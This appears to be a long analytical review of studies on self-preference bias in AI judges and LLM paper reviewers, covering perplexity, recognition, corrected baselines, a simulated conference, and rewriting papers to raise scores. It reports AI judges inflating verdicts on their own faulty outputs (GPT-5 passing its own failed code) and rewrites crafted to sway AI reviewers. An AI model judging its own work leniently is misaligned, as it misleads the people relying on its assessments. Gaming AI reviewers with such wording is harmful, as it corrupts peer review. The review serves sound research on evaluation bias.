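If a model gives the four tokens in a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that the average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a rarer synonym with a probability of 1/256 replaces the last token, the product falls to 1/4096 and the perplexity doubles to 8, although the meaning has hardly changed.

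Models tend to write tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Text by other models may also be fairly predictable to it, because they were trained on much of the same data. A preference for low perplexity could therefore lead models to favor both their own text and machine text in general.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such a preference in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person put a question to two models and voted for the better answer. They first measured self-preference in eight judges and found the most in GPT-4. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Part of that gap may come from the votes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in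 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so many of the 278 votes against it could reflect individual taste or carelessness, and a perfectly fair judge would also disagree with those.

For six open-weight judges, the team then computed the perplexity of both answers and grouped the pairs by the difference. Four of the six chose the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more often than human voters did on the same pairs. Next, the team separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. For those four judges, a given difference in perplexity led to similar choices in both groups, so who wrote the answer seemed to matter little once familiarity was accounted for. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may just be a preference for familiar text.

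The conclusion has a large gap because the team never tested the explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference. They could not get perplexity values for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. In follow-up tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models again depended on perplexity more than people did. But Chatbot Arena has no human votes on those models' answers, so the tests could not compare how the models judged their own text with how they judged other text. Perplexity also reflects more than style, since a model may find an answer unpredictable because the answer is confused or deals with something the model knows little about.

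### Self-preference among equally predictable texts

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that familiarity doesn't fully explain why AI judges favor their own text. Their 12 judges, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each output against a list of yes-or-no criteria. A program could determine the right verdict on two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, where code must pass a set of tests, and IFEval, where responses must follow instructions such as using no commas. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, the majority verdict of five judges was treated as correct.

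The measure of self-preference uses only criteria that an output really failed:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes}}$$

A judge that is equally forgiving to everyone has a ratio of 1. Unrelated models come from other model families, so a preference for other models in the judge's own family doesn't affect the ratio.

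For the nine open-weight judges, the team could compute perplexity and ask each judge whether it had written a given output. They sorted all outputs into quarters by perplexity and recomputed the ratio within each. If familiarity were the full explanation, the ratio would be close to 1 in the lowest quarter, where a judge's own outputs are compared with others that are also predictable to it. The higher quarters are of little use because judges' own outputs rarely fall in them.

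| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio for own outputs the judge recognized | Ratio for own outputs it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Self-preference remained in the lowest quarter on two of the three benchmarks, but on HealthBench it was only 3%. The evidence against the familiarity account therefore comes mainly from code, where predictability depends less on prose style. Sorting into quarters also matches texts only coarsely, so a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in the lowest quarter.

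Recognition made a bigger difference. On LiveCodeBench, judges were 1.88 times as forgiving of code they correctly identified as their own, and stricter than usual with their own code when they failed to identify it. The difference was smaller on HealthBench, though in the same direction, and within the margin of error on IFEval. This fits the older result on news summaries. But a judge may say that code is its own because the code solves the problem the way the judge would. In that case, the judge would be forgiving because it agrees with the solution, not because it recognizes the code.

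Agreement and authorship are also hard to separate in another dataset Żatuchin analyzed, from a study by Tan and colleagues (2024). Four models answered questions using two background passages, one retrieved from documents and one written by a model. Żatuchin found an own-model premium of 14.8 percentage points, whereas the abstracts had shown none. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats the answer the model would give anyway, so the premium could reflect agreement with the content rather than a preference for the wording. Something similar could happen when a reviewer's own model produced a paper's argument.

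### Warranted and unwarranted preference

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. To account for this, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks, where they could check every answer. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The team then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge's preference for its own answer was warranted if that answer was correct and unwarranted if it was wrong.

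When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own math answer from such a pair, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both can be true because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and wrong in 40. If it chooses its own answer 98% of the time when it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong, it does so correctly about 941 times and incorrectly about 34 times. About 96.5% of its self-preference is warranted, although it misses about 34 of its 40 mistakes.

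A reviewer like this would look trustworthy on average over many papers but be unreliable on the weak ones, which a conference most needs it to catch. Greater ability does not fix the problem. On the math problems and the factual questions, stronger models chose their own wrong answers over correct ones more often than weaker models did, though they had fewer wrong answers.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Pombal and colleagues later raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, but self-preference did not fall.

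### Putting both answers in one style

If wording causes self-preference, removing differences in wording should reduce it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite competing chatbot answers. The rewriting gave both answers in a pair the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and left their content nearly unchanged.

The team measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of other models chose that answer. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama's 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen was slightly biased against its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have suggested a mild bias in the other direction. In a check on 100 questions,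 the panel and human annotators agreed on about 74% of the individual pairs, and their overall shares were within three points of each other.

Żatuchin estimates that the rewriting cuts self-preference by a third to a half. The reduction is somewhat larger, about 60% for each of two models, in the example that Chen, Wang and colleagues describe in detail. Before the rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 18.7 points more often than the panel did, and afterward 7.2 points more often. For the 70B version, the excess fell from 3.3 points to 1.4.

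Much of self-preference therefore seems to depend on style. The test can't show which feature of the style matters, because putting both answers through the same rewrite removes differences in polish, familiarity and each model's habits of phrasing together. Rewriting may also make the answers more alike in general, which would give the judge less reason to prefer either one. The remaining self-preference could come from the content or from traces of the original style that the rewrite missed.

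### Correcting for an uncertain judge

There is a simpler explanation for a judge that often chooses its own wrong answer. If a model gets a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, and it may then be bad at judging anyone's answer to it. A judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer about half the time without any preference for itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to separate this from real self-preference. For each judge, they proceeded as follows:

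1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, according to an answer key or, for open-ended tasks, to models that take no other part in the test.
2. Show the judge the two answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that reference answer.
4. Show the judge each of these losing answers beside the reference answer, and average the probabilities that it votes for the losing one.
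5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 2, average over all the questions, and test whether the difference is greater than zero.

In symbols, the corrected self-preference on question *x* is

$$\Delta(x) = s(x, \text{own}, \text{ref}) - \text{average over } k \text{ of } s(x, k, \text{ref})$$

where *s* is the probability of a vote for the first of the two answers and *k* runs over the other models that also lost. The judge's own answer plays no part in the second term, so there is no self to prefer there. But the questions are just as hard.

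On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 52.8% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.5% of the time. Only the 10.3-point difference is a preference for itself, though earlier methods would have counted the full 52.8% as bias. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time on the same test, and the same subtraction left 0.3 points.

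Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues; Chen, Wei and colleagues; and Chen, Wang and colleagues. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In about a third of the model-dataset combinations, the reduction was more than 100% because the judge preferred other models' losing answers to its own. In the average, these cases offset others in which a good deal of self-preference remained. Counting each reduction above 100% as exactly 100% lowers the average only to about 85%.

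The results for news summaries fit the recognition theory least. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and for other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time. On XSUM, the figures were about 47% and 70%. Relative to the baseline, GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries. The samples were small, with 59 and 104 of GPT-4's summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. The new test also did not repeat the fine-tuning, so it did not examine the original link between recognition and preference.

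The correction depends on the judge's losing answers being comparable to other models' losing answers. Two answers can both lose to a reference answer when one is much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways, for instance by using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and got similar results. They also found that the judge's votes were about as uncertain on another model's losing answers as on its own, which fits the idea that hard questions cause most of the apparent self-preference.

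Some self-preference remained after the correction, especially in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU 23 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 19 points more often. Reasoning first, which had helped in the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, also looked less useful after the correction. Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they did it.

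This method measures only an own-model premium. Models wrote every answer, including the reference answers, so a general preference for machine-written text would raise both terms and cancel out. A preference for familiar phrasing would also cancel out, as long as the judge finds the other models' answers about as familiar as its own. The 89.6%, like the re-analysis of the abstract choices, is therefore evidence against an own-model premium but not against a shared preference for machine-written papers.

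### A large premium in code

GPT-5's results are a reason not to dismiss the own-model premium. Pombal and colleagues' ratio has a similar baseline, because it divides by the judge's errors on other models' outputs. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20.

Strong models make subtler mistakes, so GPT-5's faulty code may be harder to judge. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only the tests that both failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, both still very large. On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no sign of self-preference on HealthBench or IFEval.

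GPT-5 may pass its own faulty code because it misunderstands the problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it. A preference for its own style is probably not the main reason. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, was even more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, with ratios of 9.0 for GPT-5's code and 6.0 for its own. Related models may miss the same errors as well as prefer the same style. A majority vote of five judges from different companies cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, but did not remove the problem.

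AI judges in general vary widely in whether they favor their own text. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. A finding about one model as a reviewer is therefore weak evidence about another.

### From short answers to manuscripts

The closest thing a research paper has to an answer key is a set of noisy human scores. Someone could still adapt the Roytburg correction by collecting papers by several models that experts considered equally weak, then checking whether each LLM reviewer scores its own model's papers higher than the other models' papers. The study would need many papers to make up for the noise in the human scores. To also detect a preference for machine-written text that the LLM reviewers share, it would need equally weak papers by people.

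Conference reviewers usually score one paper at a time, which should reduce a model's preference for its own text. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two outputs directly than when they rated each output alone or checked it against criteria. Models also find it harder to recognize their own text without a comparison. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models a single summary, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any real degree, and it almost never identified a text as its own. But a full paper gives a model far more text than a news summary does, and current models may be better than GPT-4 at recognizing their own writing.

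Length could also increase self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench it rose from 0.96 to 1.10, while IFEval showed no such pattern. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. Papers are longer and harder still, and the models in Alharbi's audit missed most of the errors planted in them. A reviewer that can't check a paper's substance may instead base its score on the quality or familiarity of the prose.

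No published study seems to have tested whether LLM reviewers give higher scores to papers with lower perplexity. Two studies come close. *LLM-REVal* (2025) related the scores of 200 papers to linguistic features such as length, variety of vocabulary and complexity. Qin and colleagues examined ten other features of each manuscript, from the length of its title to the number of figures and citations. All four models in their study rated papers dense with formulas lower, relative to human ratings, than papers with few formulas. Dense notation may be less predictable for a model, but it may also just be harder to follow.

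There is some evidence that human reviewers slightly favor less predictable text. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of more than two million paper abstracts. They used only papers published after each model's training had ended, because a model's perplexity is misleadingly low on text it was trained on. Among 8,005 conference papers, those with higher perplexity got slightly higher average ratings from human reviewers. The correlation was tiny, at 0.03 for the model where it was weakest. Reviewers of higher-perplexity papers also tended to be less certain in their comments.

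If LLM reviewers do reward low perplexity, their preference may be the opposite of people's. Besides treating human and machine prose unequally, they could mark down original research, because Zhang and Evans found that perplexity reflects what a paper says as well as how it says it. Papers on lists of the year's scientific breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others, and replacing words in an abstract with synonyms changed its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation.

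A simple correlation between perplexity and LLM scores is hard to interpret, because a low score for a high-perplexity paper might be a reaction to unfamiliar wording, an unfamiliar idea or plain confusion. A single unlikely token also affects perplexity less in a longer text. Cutting one token's probability to a sixteenth doubles the perplexity of a four-token phrase, but raises that of a 10,000-token paper by only about 0.03%. Formulas, numbers and references also contribute to a paper's perplexity, though they have little to do with style. A more informative test would have a model reword the same paper in several ways, compute the reviewer's perplexity for the prose of each version, and check whether the scores change with it.

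## A simulated conference with human and machine authors

*LLM-REVal* simulated a conference in 2025 to test how LLM reviewers treat whole machine-written papers, which the experiments on summaries, answers and code don't cover. Software wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR, and an LLM-based review process scored all 200 and decided which to accept.

### How the simulation worked

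The team took keywords from the human papers and gave them to a research agent, a program that calls a language model at each step of producing a paper. The agent searched the literature, generated ideas, dropped near-duplicates and kept the ideas it ranked highest. It then planned experiments and wrote the paper section by section in the ICLR template. Nobody ran the experiments; a model predicted their results, and the agent presented the predictions in tables with a detailed analysis.

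The review process, adapted from an earlier simulator called AgentReview, had five stages:

1. Three LLM reviewers each write a review and rate the paper from 1 to 10.
2. A simulated author, also an LLM, replies to the reviews.
3. The reviewers read the replies and rate the paper again.
4. A simulated area chair, whose human counterpart weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, writes a summary and adds a rating.
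5. The process averages the seven ratings and accepts the paper if the average is at least 6.

One published example concerns a paper on the fairness of language models' predictions from tabular data. The reviewers first rated it 6, 4 and 5, then 6, 5 and 5 after the author's reply, and the area chair rated it 5. The seven ratings average 5.14, so the paper was rejected. Individual ratings deserve some suspicion, because the second reviewer's final comment mentions "a reduction in the overall rating" although that rating had just gone up from 4 to 5.

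The team compared the simulated review process with ICLR's real reviews of human papers. It matched 73.7% of the accept-or-reject decisions, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. Whether 73.7% is good depends on the mix of papers, because rejecting every paper would be right 70% of the time at a conference that accepts 30% of submissions. The correlation is better evidence that the scores loosely tracked human opinion. Both results may have benefited from the reviewer model memorizing real reviews and decisions during training. At least some of the human papers came from ICLR 2024, whose reviews and decisions were online more than a year before the release of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the reviewer model behind the main results.

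Even a perfect result on human papers would not show that the process scores machine papers on the same scale. A reviewer could rank human papers well and still add half a point to every machine-written paper.

### A small gap in scores and a large gap in acceptance

| | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Won the comparison with the paper sharing its keywords | 26% | 66% |
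| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The other 8% of comparisons were ties. A gap of 0.28 points on a ten-point scale led to a 29-percentage-point difference in acceptance rates because the scores were tightly bunched and the human papers' average was almost exactly at the cutoff.

An average of seven whole-number ratings is always a multiple of one-seventh. The lowest passing average is 6 and the highest failing one is 5.86, so on a smooth curve the cutoff lies about halfway between them, at 5.93. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

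$$\text{share accepted} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{average score} - 5.93}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For machine papers averaging 6.21 to pass 78% of the time, σ has to be about 0.37. The other reported results played no part in this estimate, so they can test it:

| | Predicted with σ = 0.37 | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers accepted | 51% | 49% |
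| Machine paper wins the comparison | 65% | 66% |
| Human paper wins the comparison | 25% | 26% |
| Tie | 9% | 8% |

The predictions assume that the paper with the higher average wins, and that two papers with the same keywords are no closer in score than any other two. They match the results closely enough that the averages, wins and acceptance rates should count as one piece of evidence, not three. All three reflect a shift of 0.28 points in scores that vary by only about 0.37. Chance is unlikely to explain the shift, since with 100 papers on each side it would rarely produce a difference above 0.1.

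The same shift would matter much less among human reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.9 in human ratings of ICLR papers, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 in the ratings of three models. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a 0.28-point advantage would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 56%. This comparison is rough because averaging seven ratings narrows the spread further for both human and model reviewers.

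The simulated conference accepted 127 of its 200 papers, a far larger share than a real one would. If it accepted only 30%, the cutoff would rise to about 6.28, and under the same bell curves, about 17% of the human papers and 43% of the machine papers would get in. The difference in percentage points would be slightly smaller, but a machine paper would be about two and a half times as likely to be accepted as a human one.

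### Other models as reviewers

The team repeated the comparison with other reviewer models on three topics: reasoning in language models, code generation and self-supervised learning.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

The three reviewers come from different companies. Even if one of them also wrote the papers, the other two did not, so an own-model premium can't be the whole explanation. This agrees with the results on abstracts. *LLM-REVal* calls the preference "a general phenomenon across diverse LLM architectures", but that is a broad claim to base on three topics and three models that are now more than a year old. All three models also read the same papers, so if the machine papers had some advantage other than their wording, every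 reviewer would have seen it.

### Human judges on 15 pairs

To check whether the machine papers were simply better, the team had people compare 15 pairs of papers, each with one human and one machine paper on the same keywords. The 13 annotators all had at least graduate-level training in computer science, and seven had reviewed papers before. Two annotators judged each pair independently. They applied ICLR's reviewing standards without knowing who had written which paper, and they could declare a tie.

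They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine paper in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. Excluding ties, a fair coin would split the 27 remaining judgments at least this unevenly about one time in four, and two judgments of the same pair are not fully independent. The check therefore doesn't establish that people preferred the human papers.

The paired comparison is better evidence of whether the machine papers deserved their higher scores, but its value depends on how the team chose the pairs. They used the 15 pairs in which the machine paper had the largest lead. In these pairs, the machine papers averaged 6.50 and the human papers 5.68, a lead of 0.82 points, which is about three times the average gap.

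A machine paper can have a large lead because it is better or because the reviewer made errors in its favor. Choosing the largest leads selects for both, so the reviewer's errors in favor of machine papers are concentrated in these 15 pairs, and it probably disagrees with people more there than in the rest. This sample therefore doesn't show that people would prefer the human paper in 57% of all the pairs.

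But selecting pairs with large leads should also have favored the machine papers. If the scores meant the same thing for both kinds of paper, the machine paper would be most likely to be better in the pairs where it had the largest lead. A lead of 0.82 points is about 2.2 standard deviations. The process's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, so the machine paper should lead by about half as much in human scores, or 1.1 standard deviations. With the scatter around this prediction, people should prefer the machine paper in about 80% of the pairs. A single annotator is noisier than the average of several conference reviewers, so 65 or 70% may be more realistic.

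The annotators preferred the machine paper in 37% of the judgments that had a winner. Choosing extreme pairs can exaggerate a disagreement, but that alone would not make annotators prefer the papers that an unbiased reviewer rated lower. At least in these pairs, the machine papers' lead does not seem to reflect merit that people could see.

The way the team prepared the papers should have made this result less likely. To hide which papers were human, they removed the figures and appendices from the human papers, along with the passages that referred to them, which probably made those papers look worse. However, annotators may have recognized machine prose and marked it down, which would have made the result more likely. Three of the annotators also co-authored the study and presumably knew what the team was looking for.

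### Whether wording explains the scores

A separate test gives the most direct evidence about wording. The team had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. Scores rose as the model polished more of a paper. The average score rose from 5.69 for the original papers to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. With a standard deviation of 0.37, that increase would raise their acceptance rate from about 26% to 51%.

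The rise of 0.25 points is nearly as large as the gap between human and machine papers, but these papers started at an average of 5.69, well below the 5.94 average for human papers overall. If the team chose them partly because they had scored low, some of those scores were low by bad luck, and a second review would have raised them without any polishing. A fresh review of the unpolished text would be the right baseline. However, bad luck would not explain why scores kept rising as the model polished more of the text, so wording probably caused at least part of the increase. The test doesn't show whether scores rose because the prose was clearer or because it was more familiar to the reviewer.

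The team also looked for features that might appeal to LLM reviewers. They measured each feature in the 100 human and 100 machine papers, excluding appendices, and correlated it with the review scores.

| Feature | Human papers | Machine papers | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the paper | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Length of sentences | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.260 | 0.432 | +0.28 |
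| Distinct two-word sequences as a share of all | 0.707 | 0.817 | +0.24 |
| Distinct three-word sequences as a share of all | 0.884 | 0.905 | +0.07 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 11.5 | 13.3 | +0.19 |
| Dependency distance | 4.24 | 5.27 | +0.20 |
| Subclause ratio | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

The Flesch–Kincaid grade estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and syllables per word. Since the machine papers had shorter sentences, their higher grade must come from words with more syllables. Dependency distance is how far apart grammatically linked words are, and the subclause ratio reflects how much a text uses subordinate clauses. Every correlation except the one for three-word sequences is statistically significant.

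These correlations are nearly useless as evidence of causes because they pool the human and machine papers. Suppose the reviewer ignored all these features and favored machine papers for some other reason. With a gap of 0.28 points between the groups' average scores and a standard deviation of 0.37 within each group, authorship would correlate with the score at about 0.35. Any feature more common in machine papers would then also correlate with the score, even though it had no effect.

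The correlations between the papers' features and their scores look just as they would if the difference between human and machine papers had produced them. No feature correlates with the score as strongly as authorship would, and every correlation has the sign that this difference would give it. Correlations among the human papers alone would be more informative, since authorship could not create them.

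Lexical diversity, the feature with the highest correlation, also has a measurement problem. The team measured it as the number of distinct words divided by total words. This ratio is higher in shorter texts because writers repeat common words like "the" and "model" more often as a text gets longer. The machine papers were 17% shorter, so their ratio would have been somewhat higher even with the same vocabulary.

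But length explains only a small part of this difference. Judging by the averages, a typical machine paper used roughly 1,990 distinct words and a typical human one 1,440, so the machine papers had a larger vocabulary despite being shorter. It is still unclear whether the reviewers rewarded the larger vocabulary. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more sophisticated vocabulary and syntax changed scores by only about 0.02 points on average. *Style over Substance?* also found little effect from richer vocabulary, but it found lower scores for cautious wording.

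Polishing moved most of the features, but not sentence structure, toward their values in machine papers. The team suggests that the features and the scores may be connected. But polishing changes many things at once, so the reviewers could have responded to a property that nobody measured.

### Revising the rejected papers

After the first round, the team had a language model revise the rejected papers in response to the LLM reviews and then resubmitted them, repeating this up to five times. They resubmitted all 22 rejected machine papers but only 35 of the 51 rejected human papers, because the original LaTeX files for the rest were unavailable.

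After the first revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the machine papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human papers. The team attributes the increase to better papers, but this time the problem of low starting scores certainly applies. These papers were in the second round because they had scored below 6, so even unchanged versions would probably have scored higher on average in a new review.

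The other reviewer models' scores can be used to estimate how much. These models also scored the rejected machine papers, but the team had not used their scores to select papers.

| Reviewer | Rejected machine papers | After the first revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

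The three models that had no part in the selection raised their scores by an average of 0.10 points, a third of DeepSeek's increase. Much of the apparent benefit of revising therefore probably came from regression to the mean, or from changes that addressed objections only DeepSeek had raised.

The table also shows that the models agreed little on which machine papers were weak. DeepSeek scored the ones it rejected 0.42 points below its average for all machine papers. For ChatGPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was only about 0.1 points, relative to their averages on the three topics. All three other models gave these papers an average score above the cutoff.

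The team also checked whether the revisions had fixed the problems that reviewers raised, and found that most of the fixable ones remained. GPT-5 sorted the comments on the 22 machine papers by whether they came up again in the second review. For those that did not, two co-authors judged whether the revision had dealt with the issue, and agreed that 81 issues had improved. The team set aside 56 issues that no change of wording could fix, such as requests for new baselines, and reports that 81 of the remaining 174, or 46.55%, had improved. However, the appendix lists 133 repeated comments and 117 others, which would leave 194 issues after the same exclusion and lower the share to 42%.

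### Papers about risks and limitations

Every machine paper was accepted by the third round, but 5% of the human papers (about five) still failed after five revisions. Low-scoring human papers often dealt with bias, risks, attacks or the limitations of a method, and the team concludes that LLM reviewers undervalue such work.

The human scores give this conclusion little support. ICLR's reviewers had given the papers that never got into the simulated conference about 5 out of 10 and had accepted one of them. That is about one in five, no better than ICLR's usual rate. The four LLM reviewers scored successive versions of these papers higher, with averages between 5.31 and 5.80, but the simulated conference rejected them because its cutoff was 6. The models would be undervaluing the papers only if they ranked them lower among the other submissions than people did.

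The team also counted negative words in abstracts. Human papers with more negative words got lower scores, while machine papers with more of them got higher scores, and the tone of the machine abstracts stayed positive throughout. The team interprets this to mean that LLM reviewers dislike a negative framing more than a difficult subject.

This is hard to accept as it stands because the list of about 50 negative words includes "bias", "harmful" and "stereotypes", but also "gap", "challenging", "sparsity" and "sensitivity", which could appear in almost any machine learning abstract. The research agent's instructions also required the abstract to explain why the problem is hard and how the paper solves it. A word like "limitation" in a machine abstract would therefore often describe a fault in earlier work that the new method corrects, while in a human abstract it may describe the main finding.

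The reviewers might then be rewarding papers that propose a solution, whatever their tone. The reviews of the paper on fairness in tabular predictions fit this explanation. All three reviewers called the subject important or at least timely, but complained that the paper offered no new way to reduce bias. Some human reviewers make the same complaint about papers that only diagnose a problem. To separate tone from substance, someone would have to describe the same negative finding in both gloomy and upbeat language and compare the scores.

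### Predicted results

The main comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that the human and machine papers shared keywords but not findings. Two papers on hallucination can have different aims, and one may be much more ambitious. Matching by keyword avoids comparing popular topics with unpopular ones, but it does not control for differences in the research itself.

The predicted results make the difference harder to interpret. Real experiments often produce mixed results, which human authors have to report and explain. A model predicting a proposed method's results can make the method beat every competitor by a convincing margin. If the machine papers' tables were cleaner or more impressive than the human ones, an LLM reviewer that trusted them would score the papers higher without any preference for their prose. The research agent had also kept the ideas it ranked highest. If models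 have similar tastes in ideas, this selection gave the machine papers an advantage with LLM reviewers that didn't depend on the writing.

The raw gap of 0.28 points therefore mixes any favoritism with a difference in the science, and repeating the main comparison with more reviewers would not separate the two. The polishing test is better evidence of favoritism because it starts from the same human paper each time, and it suggests machine wording can add about a quarter of a point. That estimate still needs a fresh baseline score and a check that the polishing did not change the content.

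*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* attributes the apparent favoritism in real conference reviews to leniency toward weak papers. That leniency alone can't explain the gap here, because the same LLM reviewer scored both groups. Overrating weak papers would bring their scores closer to those of strong papers, but not above them.

The review process accepted 78 of 100 papers whose results were predicted rather than obtained from experiments. Human reviewers can't rerun a paper's experiments either, and the annotators preferred the machine paper in a third of their judgments, so people might also have accepted many of these papers. But a process that accepts this many papers without real results is a poor screen for machine-written research, whether or not it is biased toward machine writing.

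## Human papers rewritten by a language model

When a model rewrites a human paper, the experiments stay the same and only the words should change. The two versions are therefore much better matched than two different papers paired by keyword. The same reviewer scores both versions, so its leniency cancels out. Comparing each paper with itself also removes the variation between papers, so a few dozen papers are enough to detect an effect of a few tenths of a point.

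The score difference measures favoritism only if the model changes just the wording and the original was written without a model's help. Many recent originals were not, judging by the disclosure statements that Leysen and colleagues read. Rewriting a paper that a model has already polished may change it less, so these experiments could understate how much machine wording affects the score of a fully human paper.

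### The experiment on 60 conference papers

Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite each paper's main text. The rewriters had to keep the figures, tables, appendix and approximate length, and could not run new experiments. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the rewrites. Four versions of the rewriting prompt, two rewriters and three reviewers gave 24 conditions. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

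Across the 24 conditions, rewriting raised the score by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition, and each reviewer raised the scores of more papers than it lowered. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with all three reviewers. In an earlier draft of the study, with GPT-5.1 as the only rewriter, the gain was 0.28 points.

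The random sample is an advantage over the polishing test in *LLM-REVal*, which used papers with low initial scores. Li, Wang and colleagues found that after a full rewrite, papers an AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3 rose by 1.42 points on average, while those it had scored between 8 and 10 fell by 0.88. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which can greatly inflate the gains of low-scoring papers and which a random sample largely avoids.

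However, all four prompts aimed to raise the review score, and one explicitly asked for wording that would sway an AI reviewer. The 0.45-point gain is therefore the effect of rewriting for a higher score. An author who only asks a model to tidy up the English might gain less.

### What the rewriting changed

Baumann and colleagues counted the words that the rewriting added and removed, averaged over the 60 papers.

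| Kind of word | Added per paper | Removed per paper | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging, such as "may" and "suggests" | 52.4 | 29.4 | +23.0 |
| Emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust" | 33.5 | 23.0 | +10.5 |
| Transitions, such as "however" | 43.9 | 47.1 | −3.2 |
| Academic filler, such as "novel" and "framework" | 218.9 | 223.7 | −4.8 |

They report the first row as a 78% increase in hedging. That figure compares the words added with the words removed, so it doesn't mean the rewritten papers contained 78% more hedging. The net change is 23 words in a paper of about nine pages. Hedging is also unlikely to explain the higher scores, since *Style over Substance?* found that cautious wording lowered scores. The counts show how the models rewrite papers but not what the reviewers rewarded.

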